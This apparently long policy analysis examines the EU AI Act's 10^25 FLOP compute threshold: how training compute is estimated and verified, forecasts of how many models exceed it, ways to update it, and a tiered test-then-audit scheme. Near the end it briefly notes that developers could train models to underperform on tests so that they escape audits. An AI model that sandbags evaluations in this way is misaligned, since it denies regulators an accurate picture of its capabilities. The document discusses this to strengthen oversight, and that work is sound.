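(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ (16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 5.8 × 10^6 seconds, or 67 days

The training run would have taken 45 days at 60% utilisation and 134 days at 20%. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so the two methods are consistent.

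An outsider would more often know the time and want the compute. Suppose the run lasted 70 days, or about 6.05 × 10^6 seconds:

16,384 × 10^15 × (6.05 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

This is within 5% of the figure from parameters and tokens. But the estimate falls to 2.0 × 10^25 at 20% utilisation and rises to 5.9 × 10^25 at 60%, so an outsider who has to guess the utilisation can be far off. A chip's peak speed is also typically about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format would put the estimate off by about a factor of two.

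Some developers publish only the total hours their chips ran, which is enough to estimate training compute. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues recommend this method as the main one for regulators because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. But it can't separate different kinds of work on the same chip. If the law excludes a technique, the developer has to run that technique on separate chips or count parameters and tokens instead. Erben and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to exclude particular techniques. The Commission's guidelines contain several exclusions, so a provider may need to count parameters and tokens to apply them. Chip records also miss any work that a developer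 buys from another company's model.

### When the two estimates disagree

Across 23 models, the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier research that Erben and colleagues cite found differences of up to a factor of two when some inputs were guesses.

Such an error wouldn't move Llama 3.1 405B below the European threshold, since half of 3.8 × 10^25 is still above it. It matters for any model with an estimate between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24) are in that range, so outsiders can't be sure either model is below the threshold.

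Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates and then average them, but their study recommends two different averages. Suppose a developer gets 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP from parameters and tokens and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP from its chips. The main text uses the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which gives 1.02 × 10^25. The annex uses the harmonic mean (twice their product divided by their sum), which gives 9.6 × 10^24. The model would exceed the threshold only with the main text's average.

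The Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 without breaking the accuracy rule. A provider should be able to achieve this accuracy for its own training run because it knows the utilisation and the number format. It must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, so a regulator can examine them when the estimate is close to the threshold.

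### Checking what a developer reports

A developer could underreport its training compute, by mistake or on purpose, or fail to report a training run at all. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as compute use.

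Erben and colleagues survey the ways a regulator could do this.

| Method | What it can show | Who holds the data | Legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two estimates from the developer | Whether the developer's figures fit together | The developer | Little, since the AI Office can already request them |
| Cloud records | The most compute a customer could have used with that company | Cloud companies | No clear right of access under the AI Act; client confidentiality; most data centres are abroad |
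| Customer identification | Who rents enough chips for a large run | Cloud companies | Would need new rules and foreign cooperation |
| Map of large clusters | Who owns enough chips for a large run | Cluster owners, chip sellers and public sources | Most owners and sellers are outside the EU |
| Inference from performance | Whether a reported figure looks too low | Anyone who can test the model | Little for models on the market |
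| Whistleblowers | What employees know, including about hidden runs | Staff at developers and cloud companies | EU protection may do little for staff abroad |
| Logging on the chips | How much each chip computed, and for what kind of work | Chip owners, with inspections by regulators | Would need agreement among many governments and companies |

A regulator with two estimates can calculate the utilisation they imply. Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, using 16,384 H100 chips for 70 days. At full speed, those chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the implied utilisation is 9%, well below the usual range. Either the chips did a lot of other work or the reported FLOP figure is too low. But if the developer also understated the length of the run, reporting 20 days, the implied utilisation would be a believable 32%. Matching estimates are therefore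 weak evidence of honesty when the same company supplies both.

The regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity used in training. The AI Act requires providers' technical documentation to cover energy use, training time and compute, even for models below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Open-source models below the threshold are exempt, however, which could make some of the models closest to it harder to check.

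### What cloud companies could confirm

Cloud companies have their own records of how much compute a developer uses, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls the use of such records "compute accounting". A customer's total use is an upper limit on the compute used for any single job it ran there. If a customer rented 1,000 H100 chips for 90 days, it could have performed at most about 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 60% utilisation, so it couldn't have trained a model above the European threshold with those chips alone.

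A high compute total doesn't prove that a customer trained a large model, because the customer may have used the compute for many small experiments or for running finished models. To tell these apart, the cloud company can look at how the customer used the chips. Tens of thousands of chips with fast connections between them, all busy for weeks, suggest a large training run. However, each cloud company knows only about work on its own machines.

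Location is another obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. The share is probably higher for AI, since CFG's *AI preparedness* estimates that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI compute. The EU would have to apply its law abroad or get help from other governments, especially the United States. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud companies for records and submit them as proof. Honest developers would have little to lose by taking part, but dishonest ones could decline.

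The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stricter system. Developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would confirm the notification before providing the chips. This would catch an undeclared run before it started, but only where cloud companies had to take part.

### Finding training runs that nobody declared

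Customer identification is modeled on the rules that require banks to find out who their clients are, to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would have to identify any customer who rents more than a set amount of compute, and perhaps find out who owns the customer and what the compute is for. The now-revoked Executive Order 14110 included a basic version of this for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Identification would give the regulator a list of companies to ask about, but no evidence that any of them had trained a large model.

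A map of large clusters would cover companies that own their chips. Some of the information is public. Meta, for instance, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. The same executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. The reporting requirement would therefore miss many smaller clusters that could pass the European threshold within a few weeks.

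Governments could also use records of chip sales, satellite images and data on electricity use. Erben and colleagues would keep the most intrusive monitoring as a last resort for companies that a regulator suspects of persistent fraud. Few companies own enough chips for a large run, which would limit the number of suspects.

A regulator can also use test results to look for unreported compute. If more compute usually produces better models, a model that does surprisingly well for its reported compute deserves a closer look. This check needs no secret information and works for declared and undeclared runs, but it would raise many false alarms, so an unusual result is a reason to ask questions but not evidence of a violation. Phi-4, for example, would have looked suspicious, although better data and training methods can explain its low compute figure.

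Employees may be the only source of information about a training run that a company has deliberately hidden, but a regulator can't count on one coming forward. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether this is enough. Many of the people who would know about a hidden run work in the United States or China, where the directive probably offers them little protection.

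Chips that logged their own activity would provide the strongest evidence. Erben and colleagues describe one proposal in which regulators would regularly inspect the logs and track chips through the supply chain. This could reveal both understated totals and hidden runs. But the technology isn't ready, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether it will ever be ready for rival states to use to check each other. The most optimistic expect production at scale to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

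Simpler devices might come sooner. Data centres could install power meters and network monitors that detect tampering. These would show how heavily the chips were used and how much data they exchanged, but not what they were computing.

### Why checking the number takes an audit

Most of these methods show whether a company could have trained a large model, or whether its figures look odd. To confirm a particular total, someone has to look inside the company.

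In the earlier synthetic data example, the training run took 6 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the synthetic data took another 8 × 10^24. Someone who checked only the training run would find accurate logs, matching electricity bills and a model below the European threshold. To find the compute used to generate the data, an examiner would have to ask where the 2 trillion synthetic tokens came from, identify the model that wrote them and estimate how many tokens the company discarded. If nobody had kept the discarded samples, the examiner would need server records or interviews with the staff involved.

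Casper and colleagues would make this easier by requiring an itemised report that others can audit, much like a company's financial accounts. For each activity, the developer would state its purpose, the amount of compute and how that amount was calculated. It would also justify any estimates and exemptions. An examiner could then check individual entries against invoices and logs instead of reconstructing the whole project. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports add to companies' workload and could expose sensitive information.

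Ruling out a hidden training run is even harder than confirming a declared total, because it requires accounting for all the company's chips rather than tracing one model's history. Brundage and colleagues therefore reserve that conclusion for their third assurance level.

The AI Office can't enter a company's premises to check how it trained a model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for using the new powers had only 36 staff. They can't trace the history of every model, so detailed checks would probably be most useful for models close to the threshold and those that perform unusually well for their reported compute.

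## How many models should the threshold catch, and who should move it?

If the threshold caught fewer models, the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit could examine each one more closely. A higher threshold would also free some companies from the AI Act's heaviest duties. Whether the European Commission should raise it depends on what the threshold is for.

### Two aims that pull in opposite directions

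Erben and colleagues ask the Commission to choose between two aims. One is to see the most advanced models first, to learn what is coming. The other is to cover every model that reaches a certain level of capability, including those that cost less to train and get there a year later. The first aim requires a threshold that rises as developers spend more on their largest training runs, while the second requires one that falls as methods improve.

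Suppose one threshold tracks the largest training runs, another tracks a given capability, and both start at 10^25 FLOP. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the first threshold reaches 1.25 × 10^27 after three years. If the compute needed for the capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the second falls to 4.4 × 10^23. The first is then nearly 3,000 times the second, so no single number can serve both aims for long.

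Erben and colleagues give two more reasons to raise the threshold. First, a model that was dangerous when it came out may pose less risk once defenders have their own AI models or other protections. Second, regulators have limited staff. Lowering the threshold would also bring in old models that nobody worries about, so the law might need a second rule to exclude models developed before a certain date.

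The staffing argument is weaker than it looks, at least in the EU, because providers evaluate their own models and the AI Office can read their reports and pick a few models to study. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI safety unit had about 40 people by the autumn. If a thorough evaluation took one person-year, the whole unit could do about 40 a year and nothing else, so it would have to choose among the 165 models above the threshold. That would be a reason to set priorities or hire more people, but it wouldn't justify having providers do less.

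### What the forecasts say

Erben and colleagues forecast the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates run from 25 to 2,007. That range is almost useless for planning, because an office of 36 people could get to know 25 models quite well but would be overwhelmed by 2,007.

The best check on this range is Epoch AI's own list, which covers models up to about mid-2025. Epoch AI believes 33 of them passed 10^25 FLOP and couldn't rule out another 22. Going from 33 to 2,007 by August 2026 would have taken a 60-fold increase in little more than a year, so the low end is much more believable.

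The count of 33 is itself uncertain. Epoch AI has numerical estimates for 25 of the models, and nine of those are below 2 × 10^25. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI often estimated compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch AI's later estimate of 3.8 × 10^26 would move it above the American threshold.

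Two other forecasts extend further ahead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* models how releases are distributed by training compute, then counts how many fall above each threshold. Epoch AI first projects the size of the largest training run from spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one much as they have been since 2010.

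| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues | 10^25 | August 2025 to August 2026 | None | 25 to 2,007 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10 to 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

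Epoch AI's range comes from different assumptions about investment. In the low scenario, investment in the largest cluster stalls at about $30 billion, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. In the high scenario, a single cluster costs about $1 trillion by 2030, and more than 50 models a year come close to the largest run's training compute.

The two longer forecasts roughly agree. If Epoch AI's count grows smoothly between 2027 and 2030, it reaches about 118 at the end of 2028, above the other forecast's estimate of 81 but within that forecast's range. All three forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. Epoch AI also counts only publicly known models that meet its notability criteria. Much as the Commission does, it counts models that share a pretraining run as one, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1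 are a single model in its projection.

Epoch AI estimates that there will be about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP next month, but outsiders can't check this because the leading developers have stopped publishing the necessary information. The AI Office gets that information from providers, so it could publish the number of models above each threshold without revealing anything about a particular company.

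### The proposal to move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and they want the Commission to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. The change would also bring the EU into line with the American states and South Korea.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would shorten the list. Of the 25 models for which Epoch AI's list gives a compute figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 are above it. Epoch AI's later estimates put GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 above it too.

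GPT-5 was trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, yet it outscored Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. If the estimate is right, a threshold of 10^26 would have missed the model it was meant to catch. The Commission could have designated GPT-5 individually, but a threshold is of little use if the Commission has to designate the best model in the world by hand.

Erben and colleagues describe two developments that would undermine their approach. Methods might improve faster than training runs grow, or developers might stop training larger base models and instead improve old ones with post-training that uses little compute. They say the second development would make compute-based regulation pointless, but that there was no sign of it in 2025. DeepSeek has since come fairly close to it, greatly improving its main model in a year with only about a quarter more training compute. DeepSeek is only one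 company, but its progress is the kind of sign that was missing in 2025.

They are also less committed to 10^26 than their recommendation suggests. Elsewhere in the study, they write that the current threshold "may be reasonable", depending on whether the aim is to cover only the most advanced models or a broader group that could affect society.

### Three ways to keep it up to date

Whatever number the Commission picks will need changing. Erben and colleagues consider three methods.

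The Commission could set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one tenth. The threshold would then rise automatically. But developers couldn't be sure where it would be by the time they finished training, and a leading company could shift it by choosing when to disclose a large run. It also wouldn't adjust for better methods, which let smaller runs reach the same capabilities.

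Fixed reviews, perhaps twice a year, would give officials time to consult companies and look at test results. If evaluations kept finding little risk in the models above the threshold, that would be evidence for raising it. Because training runs typically last two to six months, Erben and colleagues propose that regulators publish the range in which they expect the threshold to move, so that a change doesn't surprise developers mid-run. At recent growth rates, a threshold meant to last six months has to allow for training runs doubling in size. But companies would know the review dates and could time their training runs and disclosures around them, and a breakthrough just after a review might go unaddressed for months.

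EU procedure makes frequent changes harder. The Commission can change the threshold only through a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. With two reviews a year, one change might barely take effect before the next review began.

The third method is continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react as soon as something changed. Erben and colleagues lean towards this in the main text, although their summary recommends reviews twice a year. The body would build up expertise that an occasional committee would not, and it might fund its own experiments on how fast training methods are improving. But it would need many skilled staff, companies could find themselves above a new threshold at short notice, and they would still have reason to be strategic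 about what they disclose. Erben and colleagues suggest a minimum period between changes, with an exception for emergencies.

If the AI Office becomes that body, it would also be setting its own workload. An office short of staff could raise the threshold instead of asking for a larger budget, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had done so because of staffing or risk. An independent panel that published its advice would be a useful check, even though the Commission would still have to adopt the act.

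### A threshold at one tenth of the largest run

The first method is the easiest to try out on real numbers. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

threshold = (5 × 10^26) ÷ 10 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Grok-3, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are above a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K2.5 are below it, and Claude Sonnet 4 is exactly on it, by Epoch AI's estimate. This threshold would have picked out the leading models of summer 2025 better than either 10^25 or 10^26.

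The rule should also keep the number of models fairly steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 14 to 16 models will fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run each year up to 2028. Epoch AI's central scenario has 11 in 2030. Both figures are in the range that Erben and colleagues want, although Epoch AI's other scenarios vary from 3 to 56.

The problem is that a single new model could have moved the threshold sharply. Before February 2025, the largest training run with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5.0 × 10^24. xAI's release of Grok-3 that month would have raised it ninefold, to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B would all have dropped out of the category at once, even though they hadn't changed.

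A single wasteful run could have the same effect. Transformer notes that Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Grok 4's training run would still have excused xAI's competitors from the threshold.

To avoid this, Erben and colleagues suggest following the trend among the leading models instead of the single largest run. But nobody outside the companies knows whether the trend has continued. Grok 4 came out 17 months ago, and if training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would now be about ten times as big as Grok 4's. The threshold would then be 5 × 10^26, equal to Grok 4's training compute. Two reasonable versions of the same rule therefore give thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

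The AI Office could use the confidential figures that providers send it, but anyone could then multiply the published threshold by ten to find out how much compute the leading company had used, so the Office would have to round the threshold heavily. The law would also have to specify whether a model keeps its status once the threshold rises above its training compute. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that grew fivefold a year would pass a model trained with 10^26 FLOP after about five months, quite possibly while that model was still its developer's main product.

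### How the EU has handled its own number

Pressure to raise the European threshold began before the duties applied. A mid-2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, called 10^25 too blunt and asked for 10^26, ideally before 2 August 2025. It also asked the Commission to stop counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. Either change would reduce the number of models above the threshold. The submission preferred capability tests in the longer run, but said benchmarks were still too unsettled to give companies legal certainty.

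*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 30 July that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. France presumably had Mistral in mind. The French developer is the only EU company on Epoch AI's list, and its two models there used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Both would be far below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

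National interest wasn't the only motive. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers to warn about AI's dangers, was among the experts who supported a revision together with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. The Commission said it would brief member states on 18 September about its plans. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

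In February 2026 an internal Commission note put a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Rules for enforcing the duties for general-purpose models came first. This combination is awkward because the case for a higher threshold assumes that the Commission will use those systemic-risk criteria to designate dangerous models below it.

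Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update by April. The Digital Omnibus left the EU AI Act's threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and no delegated act or public consultation on a new threshold had become public by early December.

The Commission may now find it harder to exempt companies than it would have in 2025, because it is under attack for doing too little. Uuk recounts that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the German conservative Axel Voss accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI and criticised its enforcement of the Act. Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to regulate more.

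### The case for leaving it at 10^25

People who call the European threshold outdated usually mean that too many models now pass it, but better methods have also made each of those models more capable. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, 10^25 FLOP now achieves what took about 2.3 × 10^26 three years ago. Measured by capability, the unchanged threshold has therefore risen more than twentyfold since 2023. A new model that barely passes it should be considerably better than the 2023 version of GPT-4 that lawmakers had in mind.

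The threshold's two possible mistakes also have different remedies. If it catches a model that doesn't belong in the category, the provider knows this, has the evidence and can ask the Commission for an exception. The provider of a dangerous model just below the threshold has no reason to come forward, so the AI Office has to find the model itself, with about 40 people and few official tools. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) says that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

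Keeping the threshold stable also has some value. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and a stable threshold lets them know their duties before they commit the money.

The burden falls mostly on developers whose models are neither very large nor very good. Renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP may now cost only a few million dollars, so more small companies will pass the threshold every year, and each will have to evaluate and secure its model or argue for an exception. The Commission can reduce this burden by quickly granting exceptions to models that are clearly behind the leaders. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 now, it would no longer be notified automatically of models like GPT-5, and it has not yet shown that it can find them another way.

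## How a compute threshold and audits can work together

Wherever a legislature sets a compute threshold, some harmless models will be above it and some dangerous ones below it. These errors do less damage if crossing the threshold only starts an examination, and how far it goes depends on other evidence.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using three kinds of threshold for different purposes. As in Heim and Koessler's two-step approach, a compute threshold would select the models to examine, and a capability threshold would determine when a developer needs more safeguards. A risk threshold would set the highest acceptable likelihood of a given harm.

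Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would decide how much risk to accept, map the ways a model could lead to harm, and then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level.

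An invented example shows why the last step is hard. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly attack with a certain toxin. If experts think that 50 people a year would seriously try this with the model's help, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 50,000. No experiment with volunteers could detect such a small effect, and the guess of 50 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Testers need something they can measure, such as whether the model can correct the mistakes that usually stop amateurs. They can use the risk estimate for little more than deciding how strict to be.

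### From first notice to audit

A regulator could combine compute, tests and audits in four stages:

1. A developer that plans to pass the compute threshold notifies the regulator before training starts.
2. The developer tests the model during training and again when it is finished.
3. The results determine whether an auditor examines the company, and how thoroughly.
4. The regulator uses the auditors' findings to adjust the threshold and the tests.

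The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the voluntary code of practice, already provides a model for the second stage. Signatories run quick, often automated tests at trigger points they choose in advance. They can define these points by training compute, elapsed time, the number of people with access or the amount of inference compute. If the results are worrying, they test more widely or carry out a full risk assessment. Compute is useful here for scheduling tests, which doesn't require anyone to assume that a particular total is dangerous. For instance, a developer could test its model every time its training compute doubled.

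In the third stage, if a finished model showed no dangerous skills even with its filters off and plenty of time to reason, its developer would file the results and have no further obligations for now. If the results were borderline, an auditor could spend a few weeks checking how the company had tested the model. If the model were clearly dangerous, the auditor would also examine the company's security, its internal use of the model and how it makes release decisions. These two audits correspond roughly to the two lower assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

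If a poor test score spares developers an audit, they have a reason to test badly. The regulator would need to repeat the tests on a random sample of models and audit any developer whose results it couldn't reproduce.

A good audit result can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, at set intervals, with extra reviews when the company releases a new model or has a serious incident. Automated checks could track things that change from day to day, such as how a model responds through its public interface.

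### When the developer should give notice

Erben and colleagues identify six points at which a developer knows progressively more about a model's training compute.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Drawback of notifying then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | Approximate model size and the most compute it could use | Very uncertain |
| Model design | 1 to 3 months before | Design, rough size and amount of data | Still quite uncertain |
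| Small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | A tested design and training settings | The method may still change |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final plan and the chips set aside for it | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | The developer has already committed the money |
| End of training | Usually 2 to 6 months later | The final total | Too late to prevent anything |

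They prefer the fourth point, when the developer has settled its plans but hasn't yet used most of the compute. However, the study's lead times for this point are inconsistent, at a few days to two weeks in the main text and up to four weeks in the summary.

The AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will pass the threshold. A provider that learned this ten days before training and took the full two weeks would notify the Commission four days after training began. Legislators who want notice before training starts should set the deadline a fixed number of days before the planned start date.

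A few days' delay would hardly affect the testing of a model that takes months to train, but it matters more for security because a thief can copy an unfinished model. To check the data centre beforehand, an inspector would need the developer to report at the third point and would have to accept a rougher estimate.

Erben and colleagues want the notice to contain enough detail for the regulator to check the compute figure. The developer would list the chips for each phase of training, their expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable. It would also explain how it arrived at its estimate.

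Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens, which would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer lists 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation in its notice, training should take about 87 days. If it states a duration of 30 days, the regulator could ask about the discrepancy before training starts.

The notice can't include much information about what the model will be able to do. For the same reason, a provider would struggle at this point to prove that its model poses no systemic risk, although it could compare the plans with existing models. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend a second, more detailed submission after training and another when the model is final. They also mention the idea of asking developers to predict their model's test results. If a model did far better than its developer predicted, that would show the developer didn't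 understand what it was building and would be a good reason for a deeper audit.

Erben and colleagues suggest that developers who keep training a model indefinitely give notice when they commit to a training programme they expect to pass the threshold within a set period.

### Four developers under four rules

Four invented companies show how the combined process compares with simpler rules.

- **Alder** spends $6 billion a year on AI research. It is the developer planning the model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which will be among the best in the world.
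- **Birch** is a start-up with 30 employees. It distils a leading model into a much smaller one, using 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, and sells access to it. The small model is average on general tests but very good at breaking into computer systems.
- **Cedar** spends $200 million a year on AI research. It takes another company's open model, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training to make it work well in 40 languages. The result is no more dangerous than the original, which anyone can download.
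- **Dogwood** spends $3 billion a year on AI research. It trains a powerful model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and only its own researchers use it.

Under the compute-only rule, every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP gets a full audit, whether or not the developer releases it. Under the capability-only rule, developers test all general-purpose models for general ability and dangerous skills before release, and those that score above a cut-off get a full audit. The company-size rule requires audits of companies that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, the amount Ball and Ramakrishnan use as an illustration. The combined rule is the four-stage process with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It covers internal models, and the regulator also tests one in five released models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

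| Developer | Compute only | Capability only | Company size | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Caught before training | Caught after training | Caught before training | Caught before training |
| Birch | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught if the regulator tests it |
| Cedar | Needless audit | Cleared by tests | Rightly left alone | Notice and tests, then cleared |
| Dogwood | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught |

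The capability rule applies to Alder, but only after three months in which no outsider has checked how well the company protects its unfinished model. It doesn't apply to Dogwood, because it requires tests only for models that go on sale. A legislature could also require tests before internal use, but the regulator would still need a way to learn that the model existed. A compute notice or a list of large companies would provide one.

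Birch is the hardest case for the combined rule. If the regulator chose models to test at random, it would have a one in five chance of picking Birch's. It could improve the odds by prioritizing models that were distilled from leading ones or that perform surprisingly well for their compute. Once the tests revealed the hacking skill, the regulator could designate the model and send an auditor.

Cedar's total is 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so under the compute-only rule it goes through the same audit as Alder. The combined rule requires a notice and a few weeks of testing, which are easier for a mid-sized company to bear than the audit. But Cedar benefits only if the regulator answers quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators should be able to grant exemptions rapidly as part of the audit process.

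The combined rule does well partly because of the details of these cases. If Dogwood had trained its internal model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the rule would have missed it, since the spot checks cover only released models. A regulator could close that gap by making company size a second trigger.

### What moving the threshold costs

Some simple arithmetic shows the trade-off between missed models and the cost of audits. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose there are 400 models above 10^24 FLOP, and 24 of them are dangerous enough that an auditor would demand changes:

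- 20 models are above 10^26 FLOP, and 10 of these are dangerous.
- 80 models are between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and 8 of these are dangerous.
- 300 models are between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and 6 of these are dangerous.

An audit costs $500,000 and always finds the danger. A short set of tests costs $50,000, identifies 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. With the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a regulator that tests first and audits only the flagged models gets these results:

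tests: 100 × $50,000 = $5 million

flagged models: (0.9 × 18) + (0.1 × 82) ≈ 24

audits: 24 × $500,000 = $12 million

The total is $17 million. The regulator misses the 6 dangerous models below the threshold and about 2 that pass the tests.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Audit every model above it | Test first, then audit flagged models |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $10 million, 14 missed | $6 million, 15 missed |
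| 10^25 | $50 million, 6 missed | $17 million, 8 missed |
| 10^24 | $200 million, none missed | $50 million, 2 missed |

If every model above the threshold gets a full audit, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP finds 8 more dangerous models, at a cost of $5 million per dangerous model found. Lowering it again to 10^24 finds the last 6, at $25 million each. Full audits quickly become an expensive way to look for rare dangers as the threshold drops to include smaller models.

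Testing models first lets the regulator afford a lower threshold. For $50 million, it could audit every model above 10^25 FLOP and miss 6 dangerous ones, or test every model above 10^24 FLOP and miss 2. This is the best argument for Vanschoren's proposal to give all general-purpose models some inexpensive tests.

But this advantage depends on how well the tests identify dangerous models. If they identified only half of them, testing everything above 10^24 FLOP would cost about $45 million and miss 12 dangerous models, twice as many as auditing everything above 10^25 FLOP. Developers could therefore make the cheaper process miss more dangerous models than the expensive one by training their models to do badly on the tests.

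Spot checks are a compromise. If the regulator kept the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, tested first and also tested 60 of the 300 smaller models, the total cost would rise from $17 million to about $24 million, and the regulator would find one more dangerous model on average. That is a poor return if finding dangerous models is the only aim, but spot checks also provide information that audits above the threshold can't.

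### Using findings to move the threshold

If auditors keep finding nothing wrong with models above the threshold, their audits can show that it is too low. The audits can't show that it is too high, because they don't cover the models below it. A regulator that relied only on these audits would tend to keep raising the threshold, even while smaller models were gaining dangerous capabilities.

Random spot checks can correct this bias, although small samples are unreliable. In the illustration, 2% of the models below the threshold are dangerous. A random sample of 60 would contain about one dangerous model on average, but roughly one sample in four would contain none, so a single year without a bad result would be weak evidence that the smaller models were safe. The regulator should also record which models it chose at random and which it chose on suspicion, since it can use only the random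 ones to estimate how many dangerous models it is missing.

While dangerous models below the threshold are rare, it makes sense to designate them individually, as Erben and colleagues prefer, and leave the threshold where it is. If spot checks found 30 dangerous models among the 300, designating them one at a time would be slower than changing the rule.

After some audit findings, the regulator should change the tests or the counting rules instead of the threshold. If an auditor finds a hacking skill that the short tests missed, the regulator should add harder hacking tasks. If a company left the compute for synthetic data out of its total, the regulator should clarify what to count.

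Developers can also warn the regulator of changes before they show up in audits. Under the European Commission's code, signatories tell the AI Office when a model's development materially changes the risk landscape. They might report a new design that uses much less compute or a newly discovered scaling law. This could give the AI Office early evidence that its compute threshold was becoming a less reliable indicator of risk, if companies were willing to describe their most valuable discoveries.

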